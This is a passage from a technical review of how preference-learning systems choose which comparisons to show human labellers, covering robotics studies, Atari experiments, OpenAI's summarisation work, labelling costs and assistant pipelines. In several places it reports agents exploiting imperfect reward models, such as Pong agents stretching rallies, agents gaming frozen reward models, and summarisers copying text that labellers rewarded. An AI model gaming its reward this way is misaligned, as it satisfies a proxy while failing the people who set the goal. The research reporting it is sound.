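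A batch needs variety as well as high scores. The ten highest-scoring pairs may be nearly redundant, and the learner can't use the first answer to skip the other nine because it chooses the whole batch before seeing any answers. Bıyık and Sadigh kept the 200 best of 500,000 random pairs and tried four ways of reducing them to ten. The most effective method found the two most similar pairs, dropped the one with the lower score, and repeated this until ten were left. Taking the top ten was the least effective. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) later used a probability model that gives higher probability to sets of dissimilar items, and tested it on 100 simulated reward functions.

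On an artificial task designed for a fair comparison, the batch methods learned faster than asking random questions but slower than choosing one question at a time. The slower learning was expected, because the batch methods wait for ten answers before updating. On two of the other tasks, however, the one-at-a-time method did poorly, and the researchers suspected that its search was settling on bad questions.

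They then had ten people answer 150 questions chosen in batches. About 70 were enough for safe and sensible driving, and about 100 for tossing the ball. Most participants wanted much the same driving style, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road. This part of the study did not compare the chosen questions with random ones, so it shows that the method works with people but not how many questions it saves.

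### Questions that people can answer

Volume removal chose some questions that people found nearly impossible to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right, a robot using volume removal splits the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, two speeds that hardly anyone could tell apart.

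The researchers proved that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories. A person can only guess between them, so every model predicts 50%, as for the first pair in the table. The method had worked in practice because its search usually missed the highest-scoring question and returned a more useful one.

Information gain gives identical trajectories a score of zero, the lowest possible. It favours questions whose answer the learner cannot predict but the person can give confidently. The researchers didn't have to add a separate rule to keep questions easy, because the formula's second term already penalises questions people would have to guess at.

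In simulations with 100 randomly generated reward functions, information gain learned significantly faster than volume removal on all four tasks. The simulated users also gave far fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, though only slightly fewer than with random questions. Volume removal may therefore have learned more slowly partly because it chose questions that users often answered wrongly, a problem that random selection doesn't have.

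Next, 15 people answered questions about the driving and ball-tossing simulations, and 12 about a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also watched the behaviour learned from each set of answers and preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions. The study again did not compare the methods with random questions.

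Bıyık and colleagues also added a stopping rule. The learner subtracts a penalty for asking each question from the question's information gain, and stops when no question has a positive result. This resembles the analysts' rule for ending an interview, but an analyst could compare the burden of a question with the improvement in a decision. With information gain, somebody has to decide how many bits are worth a minute of a person's time. The researchers set this scale by running the method on 100 simulated users.

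### Why a few dozen answers were enough

The robotics studies described each trajectory with very few hand-chosen features. Bıyık and Sadigh used three to six per task. For driving, these were the car's position in its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other vehicles, so the learner had to find only four weights. If each weight could take 100 values, there would be 100 million combinations, and 27 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers could in principle identify the right one. A neural reward model must also learn which features matter, and may have millions of adjustable numbers.

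The reward was also linear, a weighted sum of the features. If someone accepts a slower trip in return for more distance from the next car, the learner applies the same trade-off on every road. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues assumed a simple reward because data from people operating physical robots are expensive, they explain in the journal version (2021) of *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020). They also reduced the number of questions by having people demonstrate the task first. The learner roughly estimated the weights from the demonstrations, then refined them using comparisons.

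Finally, the learner could sample from the posterior with little computation. It had so few weights that it could represent its uncertainty with 1,000 possible sets of them. To predict an answer with each set, it multiplied the weights by the differences between the two trajectories' features and added up the products. It had to calculate the features of all 500,000 candidate pairs only once. A learner with a large neural network would have to train several networks, or approximate the posterior in some other way, and then run the resulting models on every candidate pair.

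Sadigh warns in the thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017) that a person's true reward may not be a weighted sum, or may depend on a feature the designers left out. The learner may then never find the true reward, however many questions it asks. Sadigh used 100 comparisons from one person to estimate how wrong a learned model of a human driver might be. In simulation, an error of that size would not have caused a crash when a self-driving car changed lanes, but it could have caused one at an intersection.

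A more flexible reward function can avoid some of these errors, but it needs more data. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues describe this trade-off for robots that learn from demonstrations. They write that some methods depend on a rigid structure such as a weighted sum, while less structured ones need enormous amounts of data.

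## Did choosing by uncertainty help neural reward models?

Christiano and colleagues built reward models without the hand-chosen features that had let the robotics studies learn from few answers. Their model for simulated robots was a small neural network, and their model for Atari games took screen images as input. They used 700 comparisons for a robotics task and 5,500 for an Atari game. They estimated that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but used less than ten times as much human time, because people judged short clips instead of whole trajectories.

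The models needed many labels, so better-chosen queries could have saved a good deal of work. Choosing by uncertainty helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Collecting fresh clips as the policy changed mattered much more.

### How the system picked its pairs

The system trained each of its three reward models on a different resampling of the comparisons. It put their scores on a common scale and trained the policy on the average.

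The system drew ten random candidate pairs for every pair it would show the labeller. Each model added up its predicted rewards over each clip and used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which clip the labeller would prefer. The system then sent the labeller the pairs whose three predictions had the highest variance. If the models gave clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the variance would be 0.107. If they gave it 60%, 50% and 40%, the variance would be 0.007, and the pair would probably not reach the labeller.

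Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation. They wrote that the system would ideally pick queries by their value of information, but they left that to future work.

The clips came from the policy as it learned. On the robotics tasks, the system collected a quarter of its comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest during training, at a rate that halved over the first two million time steps. This schedule was meant to provide a good reward model from the start and correct it as the policy reached new situations. On Atari, the reward models trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would carry enough weight.

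### Removing one part at a time

The researchers ran ablations, removing parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. They replaced the human judges with a simulated one that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. One variant kept the three reward models but picked queries at random. Another used a single reward model and also picked queries at random, since it had no ensemble to measure disagreement. A third used only queries from the beginning of training.

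Choosing queries by uncertainty did not consistently work better than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues reported that their selection rule made performance worse on some tasks. Clarke's Oxford master's dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), describes the same results as an improvement over random queries on some tasks, and no significant difference or a loss on others.

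Gathering all the queries at the start of training worked badly. As a policy learns, it visits new situations, and a reward model trained only on early clips captures just part of the true reward. A policy that maximises this partial reward can behave bizarrely. In the table tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. This is probably because an untrained policy misses most balls, so the early clips show many lost points and few winning shots. If the system had kept collecting clips, the judge would have seen the long rallies and could have preferred clips in which the agent scored. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

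### Random clips on Atari

The next year, several of the same researchers abandoned selection by uncertainty. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using comparisons and recordings of an expert's play, and picked clips uniformly at random. They would have preferred to use uncertainty, but they reported, without giving figures, that the ensemble had not improved on random choice and had slowed down updates to the reward model. Their system updated the reward model 500 times in each run, using 6,250 small batches of comparisons each time, and an ensemble of three would have tripled that work.

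Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens without fresh labels. They froze reward models from successful runs with 6,800 comparisons and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had learned alongside their reward models, although a finished reward model should make a game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. They found behaviour that the frozen model overrated, so the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. In normal training, the judge would have seen this behaviour as soon as it became common and marked it down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of this kind only when they froze the reward model.

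The frozen models had enough labels, but those labels described another agent's behaviour, and a new agent could reach situations that the old one had rarely or never visited. Ibarz and colleagues reported no such collapse in the other six games, so fresh labels were not essential in every game. Still, a lack of fresh labels could ruin a run, while the researchers saw no harm from choosing queries without regard to disagreement.

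### Seven explanations for the mixed results

Choosing queries by uncertainty had worked well for reward functions with hand-chosen features, so Clarke investigated why it worked less well with neural networks. Clarke tested seven possible explanations using an ensemble of five reward models and a simulated judge, counting how many labels an agent needed to solve a task. Most of the tests used CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright.

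One possible explanation was that Christiano and colleagues kept updating the same reward models instead of retraining them from scratch after each set of labels. Early comparisons therefore influenced the models more than late ones, which could have distorted the uncertainty estimates. Clarke found that retraining from scratch reduced the number of labels needed both for random queries and for those chosen by BALD, the information-gain method, and the two performed about equally. Another possible explanation was that Christiano and colleagues collected up to 500 labels in a batch, and a batch of high-scoring pairs can contain many near-duplicates. BALD needed fewer labels when Clarke had it choose one pair at a time instead of ten, so large batches were part of the problem. But even then, BALD did no better than random choice on CartPole.

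Clarke tested whether a different formula or measure of uncertainty would help. Over 20 runs, none of four methods (BALD, ensemble disagreement, predictive entropy and variation ratios) differed significantly from random choice. Variation ratios give the same score as volume removal when there are only two possible answers. Replacing the ensemble with dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much its predictions vary, also made no significant difference.

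A fifth possibility was that the uncertainty estimates were bad. To test this, Clarke took 50 candidate pairs and added 50 copies of one of them. About half of the random queries were now wasted on copies, and random choice did much worse. BALD was hardly affected, because once one copy was labelled, the others scored low. Its estimates were therefore good enough to avoid exact duplicates, which is easier than ranking pairs that are all different. However, the average information gain was higher in the pool full of copies (0.16) than in the ordinary pool (0.06), when it should have been lower, which counts against the estimates.

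Clarke's explanation was that CartPole is too easy. Before a reward model has seen any labels, disagreement within an ensemble reflects only the networks' random starting values, and it takes time to become informative. Earlier work on classifying images had found no advantage for BALD over random choice in the first 50 or so labels. Agents solved CartPole with about 30, so training ended before the estimates became reliable. Clarke discarded another task, Acrobot, after finding that agents could sometimes solve it with a reward model that had never seen a label. Wilson and colleagues had also found that random questions were enough on their version of Acrobot.

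The seventh explanation was that the agent produced too few informative clips for any selection rule to find. Clarke tested the last two explanations on a grid of 16 squares, where the agent earned a reward for reaching a goal. When the agent moved at random, 17% of its clips included the reward. With randomly chosen queries, it solved this task using very few labels, and BALD did no better, although Clarke ran the comparison only once. Clarke then put a square of lava near the goal, with a penalty for stepping on it, and shortened each clip to a single step, so that about 95% of clips contained neither reward nor penalty. On this harder task, choosing by uncertainty beat random choice on average over three runs.

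Clarke concluded that whether selection helps depends on how many labels the reward model needs and how often the agent produces informative clips. If the model needs few labels, its uncertainty estimates are poor for most of training, and if informative clips are too rare, there are none to select.

While the agent is still moving at random, about 31% of random pairs in the simple grid include a clip that reaches the goal, but only about 10% of those in the lava grid include a reward or a penalty. Choosing queries at random therefore soon yields enough goal-reaching clips in the simple grid. Clarke's program drew ten candidates for every query, so in the lava grid each query's pool held on average about one pair with a reward or a penalty, which a good acquisition function could select.

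Selection stops helping when informative clips are much rarer. Suppose that one clip in 100,000 is informative and a program picks 500 pairs from a pool of 5,000. The pool contains 10,000 clips, so it has only about a 10% chance of including an informative one. Scoring every possible pair is rarely practical, since 10,000 clips make about 50 million pairs.

Clarke was unsure how often this problem arises in realistic tasks, but gave the Atari racing game Enduro as an example. An agent that explores at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so a simulated judge is shown little behaviour worth preferring. Ibarz and colleagues had found a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where comparisons alone led to no progress. Expert recordings helped a great deal in both games because they guided the agent to parts of the game it would not have found by itself, which a rule that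 only chooses among existing clips cannot do.

The choice of formula did matter in the lava grid, where variation ratios did significantly worse than ensemble disagreement. This surprised Clarke. A likely reason is that about 90% of random pairs consisted of two clips with no reward or penalty. Once the models have learned that such clips are equally good, they all give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, so variation ratios favour these pairs and ensemble disagreement does not.

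Clarke's account fits the mixed results, but the evidence that selection can help comes from three runs on one tiny grid. Clarke thought the grids were far from ideal because their rewards were so sparse that the simulated judge's preferences did not resemble a person's.

### Later tests on simulated robots

Two later studies compared selected queries with random ones on harder tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a simulated robot arm on tasks such as opening a drawer or closing a window. Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement improved results on some tasks, particularly opening the drawer, and made no difference on others.

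They saved far more labels by training the arm's reward model on comparisons from ten other tasks before the arm began a new one. The model then needed about a twentieth as many labels as an earlier method, which had used 25,000 for opening a drawer. This earlier training took 1.5 million comparisons, but a program generated them from known reward functions, so nobody had to label them. For these tasks, training on many automatically generated comparisons reduced human work more than careful selection did.

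*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to balance the preferences of several judges, such as one who wants a robot to run fast and another who wants it to save energy. On a simulated running robot, the researchers compared random pairs with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. Over five runs, the uncertain pairs gave consistently but only slightly better results. The researchers kept random choice as their default because it achieved most of the benefit without the extra computation.

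Clip length made more difference. With 300 queries per judge, agents learned faster at first from clips of one or 35 steps, but those trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving. Christiano and colleagues had similarly found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons with single frames than with clips.

Adikari and colleagues' test also differed from the earlier ones in that the robot recorded all the clips before training on the task began. New labels kept arriving, but they described old behaviour. The agents still learned well, although Christiano and colleagues had found that early queries alone worked badly. The range of behaviour in the early clips may explain the difference. Christiano and colleagues took theirs from an untrained policy, while Adikari and colleagues first spent 100,000 steps rewarding the robot for visiting as many different situations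 as possible. When they skipped this stage, the agents scored lower. A broad enough set of early clips may therefore reduce the need for fresh ones, at least on a task where a robot can explore most of the relevant behaviour beforehand.

### Pairs that people could not tell apart

The ablations by Christiano and colleagues, Clarke, Hejna and Sadigh, and Adikari and colleagues all used simulated judges, which, unlike people, can detect the smallest difference in reward. When Hejna and Sadigh showed people the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most, the two clips often looked identical. For example, the robot's joints might be in very slightly different positions.

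Choosing questions by information gain is supposed to avoid those that people would have to guess at, but this only works if the reward models predict a near-random answer to them. Two models may confidently predict opposite answers for a pair of clips that barely differ. The pair then scores highly, even though a person can't see the difference.

Wrong answers are especially harmful when a reward model has to learn from few labels. In a test with four people on a simpler reaching task, performance began to decline when a person's answers matched the true reward less than 75% of the time. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip difficult pairs and showed them more pairs chosen at random. Each skip still counted towards the labelling budget.

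## Why did language-model teams move to large batches?

In 2019 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI applied reward models to text. They kept collecting fresh labels as the policy changed, but no longer chose queries by uncertainty. A year later they also stopped collecting labels during training and instead sent people large batches of comparisons. They explained in detail why continuous collection had gone badly, but not why the batches had no selection rule, so the reasons have to be inferred from the team's costs and from experiments on other tasks.

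### Collecting labels during training

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book, and people picked the happiest continuation for one task and the most vividly descriptive for the other. In the other two, it summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or posts from Reddit. The Reddit task is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label Reddit users put on their own summaries.

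For each query, the system took a random text, drew four responses from the current policy and asked a labeller to pick the best. Showing four responses let labellers compare more options for each text they read. No formula ranked the candidates, so the data were on-policy but otherwise random. The labellers worked through Scale AI, a data-labelling company.

The policy wrote two million responses during training, and a schedule set how many labels the system needed before the nth response:

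l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Most labels were due early. Of the labels not collected before training, 44% were due a quarter of the way through training and 75% by the halfway point. If labels arrived late, training paused. To keep the labellers supplied, the system sent out more queries whenever the total sent fell below the number of labels due so far plus 1,000, so at least 1,000 queries were always open.

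The team fitted the reward model before training the policy, then retrained it 19 times, each time after the same number of new labels. For each retraining, they started again from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. For comparison, they trained policies offline, using only labels of the original model's outputs.

### What the fresh labels gained

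On the style tasks, fresh labels made little or no difference. With 5,000 labels each, the online model won 50% of comparisons for happiness and 52% for descriptiveness. These tasks also needed few labels, since models trained on 5,000 did as well as models trained on 20,000.

Labellers usually preferred the online model's summaries. For TL;DR, Ziegler and colleagues report a win rate of 71% in their introduction but 64% in their results table, which also lists 65% for news articles. Each figure in the table is based on 1,024 texts, and three labellers voted on each text.

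The figures in the same table appear noisy. On TL;DR, a model trained on 60,000 labels lost 60% of its comparisons with a model trained on 30,000. More data is unlikely to have made the summaries worse, so chance differences between training runs may be nearly as large as the online model's advantage. The online model also did better on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, but the researchers warned that this gap might be mostly noise. Repeating the runs with human labels would have cost too much.

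### The trouble with continuous collection

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they needed online data for their best summaries, but that collecting it had major disadvantages. One was the difficulty of engineering a single system to gather labels, retrain the reward model and train the policy at the same time. This system took longer to build than separate programs would have, and a bug in any part broke the whole run.

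Debugging was also slow because the researchers could not easily change one part while keeping the others fixed. They often switched to offline training to find a fault, then switched back until the next one appeared.

Quality control suffered most. Scale normally checked its workers by mixing in test questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed. These questions used outputs from the original model. As the policy changed, its outputs stopped resembling those in the tests, so workers could in principle tell which questions were tests. Because the team also wanted answers quickly, the reward model might already have trained on a poor worker's labels by the time Scale identified that worker.

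The resulting policies copied 71% of their summary sentences straight from the post on TL;DR, and 98% from the article on news. Yet labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% of the time on news. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the team had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. The researchers also suspected that some labellers checked only for copied sentences because this was fast. They said they had missed the problem because online collection made quality control harder.

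They judged from experience that a slower process would produce better labels, but they had no slowly collected labels to compare with. They had expected online data to be crucial, so they asked for the same fast turnaround in the offline experiments.

They proposed batches as a middle ground. A team would collect labels only between training runs and keep the reward model fixed while the policy trained. Each batch could take much longer to label, and the researchers could work on one component at a time.

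They also pointed out that batches suit active learning. Because the labels train only the reward model, a team could use any existing batch-selection method to choose which of the policy's outputs to label. Their argument for batches was therefore compatible with choosing queries by uncertainty.

### Batches and better-trained labellers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues adopted large batches in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where they trained larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They called their method offline, but it was batched in the sense used here because they alternated between collecting labels and retraining. They trained four generations of reward models, on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons, whereas the online system had trained 20 reward models in a single run.

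At the same time, they changed how they worked with labellers. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers preferred and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls to discuss disagreements. The team also dismissed the worst-performing labellers.

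Agreement improved a lot. The figures below are for summaries written by each project's starting model or, in 2020, by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human-written summaries.

| | Labeller and researcher agree | Two researchers agree | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four | 38% | 61% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two | 77% | 73% | 50% |

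Choosing between two summaries is easier than choosing among four, so the percentages are not directly comparable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, labellers' agreement with researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. Agreement between researchers barely moved, going from 0.48 to 0.46, so the summaries had probably not become much easier to judge.

The 77% also covers only one kind of pair. Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73% across all the reward model's training data, ranging from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to 85% for the best labellers on the easiest.

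The improvement cannot be attributed to batching alone, because the team never tested batching separately from the new training. Batching probably helped by leaving time for the training and discussions, but a team could also train its labellers carefully and then collect labels online.

The copying results are also weak evidence for batches. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy copied slightly less than the supervised model it started from, but Ziegler and colleagues had already found that first training a policy on human-written summaries greatly reduced copying. On TL;DR, it cut the share of copied sentences from 71% to 6%, even with online labels.

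### How the team put its pairs together

In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. They describe no rule for ranking pairs by uncertainty, but they list how many comparisons came from each combination of sources.

About 63% of the comparisons involved only human-written summaries and the outputs of supervised models. About 23% included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so most of the data did not come from the kind of policy the reward model would later train. About 44% compared a human-written summary with a model's. These comparisons also helped the team check whether labellers' standards were drifting, since a given model's win rate should stay constant.

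About 18% of the comparisons included a best-of-N summary, which the team made by drawing between 8 and 512 summaries from a supervised model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model's scores therefore influenced what some labellers read, but the selected summary could be one for which the model's uncertainty was already low.

Several of the team's other choices favoured quantity. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair so that it could label more pairs. Dropping labels that labellers were unsure about made the reward model less accurate, and excluding the less reliable labellers did not help.

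Yet by then, extra labels improved the reward model only slightly. Doubling the number of comparisons raised its accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. If this trend held, a selection rule that made every label as useful as two random ones would have raised accuracy by about 1.1%. The rule could instead have reached the same accuracy with half the labels, so its value depended largely on what the labels cost.

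### Why the batches had no selection rule

Neither team said why it did not select queries by uncertainty. The disappointing tests of 2017 and 2018 are an obvious possible explanation, since some of the same researchers had run them. Several practical reasons are also plausible, though some are weaker than they seem.

Ziegler and colleagues named slow answers as a problem for online collection. Slow answers would also affect a selection rule, because with 1,000 queries always open, the reward model may have changed before anyone answers a query the rule chose. Batches remove the time pressure but give the rule few chances to learn from the answers. With four generations of reward models, a rule could have used new labels to guide later choices only three times, and one of those times it would have chosen about 31,000 comparisons at once.

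Labellers' schedules also matter. Christiano and colleagues found that contractors labelled at uneven rates, which sometimes concentrated the labels in a narrow range of the agent's behaviour. They blamed one simulated robot's irregular progress on a single contractor who had departed from the schedule. Lambert reports that commercial buyers must now book labelling in fields such as mathematics and programming weeks ahead, and often cannot postpone it. A team therefore needs its queries ready when the labellers are available, even if its reward model is not ready.

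**Quality control** was a stated reason for leaving online collection, and it doesn't rule out a selection rule within a batch. But a rule that favours pairs the reward model is uncertain about may also favour pairs that people find hard to judge. Even researchers agreed only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs in the 2020 project. Disagreement on such pairs is weak evidence that a labeller is careless, so a batch full of them would make poor labellers harder to detect, though neither team made this argument.

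The complaints about software were also about running everything at once. In a batched system, selecting queries adds one step between training runs, so the engineering difficulty teams cited is a weak reason not to do it.

**The computing needed to measure uncertainty.** This reason is inferred, and a rough calculation suggests that it was not decisive. Suppose Stiennon and colleagues had used the 2017 method, with three reward models and ten candidate pairs for every pair shown. For 65,000 comparisons, they would have had to generate 1.3 million summaries and score each one with all three reward models. One of their reinforcement-learning runs, in which the policy wrote a million summaries and trained on them, took about 320 GPU-days for the largest model (the work of 320 graphics processors for a day). Selection would probably have taken no more computing than another such run. That is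 a lot of computing, but the project also used thousands of hours of labellers' time.

A team has to choose a selection rule before it knows whether the rule will work. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested several rules on classifying short texts. At least one rule beat random choice in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and amount of data. But the best rule varied, and any single rule chosen in advance did less well. To find out whether a rule is helping, a team must also label a random sample for comparison, which uses up labels the rule was meant to save.

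### Labels that outlast the model

Choosing pairs by uncertainty also makes a dataset specific to the model that selected it. Pairs that one reward model is uncertain about may be easy for its successor, which may be uncertain about other pairs that nobody labelled. People often keep labelled data long after they have replaced the model, because the data are so expensive to collect.

Lowell and colleagues measured this effect by training one model on data that another had chosen. They used three kinds of classifier on four datasets, including film and customer reviews. Each model began with a small random sample and then repeatedly picked the texts it was least sure about. They averaged the results over ten runs.

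Models trained on data they had selected themselves beat models trained on random data in 60.9% of cases, but models trained on data selected by a different model did so in only 37.5%. For example, an LSTM, a type of neural network, separated factual sentences from opinions with 87.6% accuracy when trained on data it had selected, 86.7% with random data, and 85.8% with data selected by another type of network, though these differences are small.

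The problem did not appear in every task. When models had to find names of people and places in text, chosen data consistently beat random data, even if another model chose it. But the problem did appear in this task with later models. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) reports that neither BERT nor ELECTRA, two pretrained language models of similar size, could replace the other in choosing the data.

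None of these experiments tested reward models, and neither OpenAI team gave reuse as a reason for its choice of queries. But Stiennon and colleagues relied heavily on reuse. They trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far, used the same labels for models of different sizes, and then published the dataset for other researchers. Pairs chosen to suit their first reward model would have stayed in the training data for all the later ones.

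### What a label costs

Christiano and colleagues made an economic argument, though it concerned Atari games. Training an agent for a day cost about $25 in computing. The 5,000 labels took about five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. At those prices, halving the labels would have saved $18, less than the cost of a day of training.

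Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip, and finding good labellers adds to the cost. Ziegler and colleagues noted that test questions and discarded answers could easily cost more than the useful labels in a short project. A selection rule reduces only the number of useful labels needed, so much of that expense remains. More recently, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reported that crowdworkers on a language task cost $41 per 100 examples, but $93 per 100 usable ones once the researchers had dropped the unreliable workers.

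Recent prices vary widely with the task. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of collecting new preference data for language models. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid people to identify hostility towards immigrants in TikTok comments. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers labels for what reviewers like or dislike about a product, and *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) covers scientists' proposals for experiments.

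| What the judge assesses | Human price | AI price |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between responses (Banerjee and colleagues) | $1.30 | $0.01–0.02 |
| One short comment (Hakimi and colleagues) | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| One review, labelled by three people (*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*) | £0.41 | $0.0025 on the team's own machines, $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro |
| One scientific proposal (*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*) | $54.90 for a review | $0.0046 for a comparison |

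The $1.30 is an estimate based on labour costs that another team reported in 2022, while the AI price beside it covers writing the conversations as well as judging them. For helpfulness data, the human price is about 130 times the AI price. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a human preference label and $0.06 for an AI one, a ratio of about 11. AI labels are not always cheap, though, as the price for GPT-5.2 Pro shows.

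These prices make selection more attractive for human labels and less attractive for AI labels. At $1.30 each, 65,000 human comparisons would cost about $85,000, so a rule that halved the number could save about $42,000. The saving would be far larger if each judgment needed an expert. But it depends on the buyer being able to order fewer labels. Lambert puts one of the smaller six-week contracts for preference data at around $500,000, and describes teams that had to keep collecting after losing confidence in the models producing the responses. A rule that reduces the need for labels halfway through such a contract may not save any money.

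With AI labels, the same 65,000 comparisons of summaries would cost about $1,300, and halving the number would save about $650. But if a team selected one pair to label from every ten candidates, it would have to generate five times as many pairs as before, even with half the labels. Generating the extra pairs could easily cost more than the team saved on labels. If labeling a pair costs about as much as generating it, a team may as well label every pair it generates.

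Hakimi and colleagues tested this alternative. They simulated active learning with up to 530 human labels, worth $44, and none of the four selection rules reliably beat random choice. GPT-5.2 labelled the entire pool of nearly 26,000 comments for $28, and classifiers trained on its labels did better than those trained on human labels. The AI labels had this advantage only when the model answered the same two simple questions as the people, instead of making one overall judgment. The task was also ordinary classification, where a comment has the same label whichever model reads it.

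Banerjee and colleagues compared human-labelled and AI-labelled preference data at equal cost. They trained three language models on one or the other and had another AI model judge the results. Most of the improvement from AI-labelled data came within the first few hundred dollars, and further spending helped little. Human-labelled data caught up on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models, and it never caught up on summaries.

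Using an AI judge may have favoured the AI-labelled data, although on helpfulness the judge agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, close to the 80% rate at which the annotators agreed with each other. Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI-labelled data perform comparably.

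## How do production pipelines decide what gets compared?

OpenAI's summarisation team picked its pairs by informal judgment, and the developers of general-purpose assistants have mostly done the same with far more data. Their papers describe many deliberate choices of prompts, models and pairs. But only one of the main pipelines below uses a reward model's mistakes to determine which pairs to label next.

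### Four pipelines from 2022 to 2024

Four papers give enough detail for a comparison: Ouyang and colleagues' paper on InstructGPT (March 2022), Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), and Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). None of them describes an uncertainty score for choosing what to compare.

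| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | Customers and contractors | Crowdworkers, during conversations | Annotators | Annotators |
| Which models answered | Mostly models trained on written demonstrations | A starting model at first, policies trained by reinforcement learning later | Two variants of the chat model | Two different models |
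| What the judge did | Ranked four to nine responses | Chose one of two | Chose one of two and rated the difference | The same, and could then improve the winner |
| Amount of data | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm | 1,418,091 comparisons | Percentages only |
| New models | Some comparisons used later policies | Roughly weekly for about five weeks | Weekly batches of labels, five main versions | Six rounds |

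InstructGPT's count of 33,000 prompts understates its comparison data, because each ranking contains many pairs. The rankings imply between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses the contractors ranked for each prompt. In a ranking of nine, every response appears in eight pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same response up to eight times in one pass, which explains the overfitting that OpenAI saw.

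Keeping a ranking together avoids the problem. The reward model scores each of the K responses once, and a single update uses all the differences between the scores:

loss for one prompt = average of −log P(preferred response beats the other) over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs

Because this is an average, a ranking of nine counts no more than a ranking of four, although it contains six times as many pairs. Training also takes less computation because the model processes nine responses instead of 36 pairs.

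Customers had seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so contractors wrote the first prompts for InstructGPT. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included worked examples, and others were based on requests people made when they joined OpenAI's waiting list. Once customers could use an early InstructGPT, their prompts largely determined the mix of tasks. About 46% of these prompts asked for new text, such as a story, and only 4% asked for a summary.

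### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Anthropic asked crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with its models. At each turn, the worker read two responses, chose the more helpful one and continued the conversation from it, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. Each choice therefore shaped the next query, although nobody calculated which query would be most useful.

Workers first compared responses from a model that behaved much like one prompted with examples of good conversations. Anthropic trained a reward model on these comparisons and, in the next stage, used it to pick the best of several responses, usually 16, for workers to compare. In the last stage, workers talked to policies trained by reinforcement learning, which Anthropic replaced about once a week. Anthropic called this "iterated online" RLHF, but it was batched collection in the sense used here, because the team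 trained new reward models and policies for each round.

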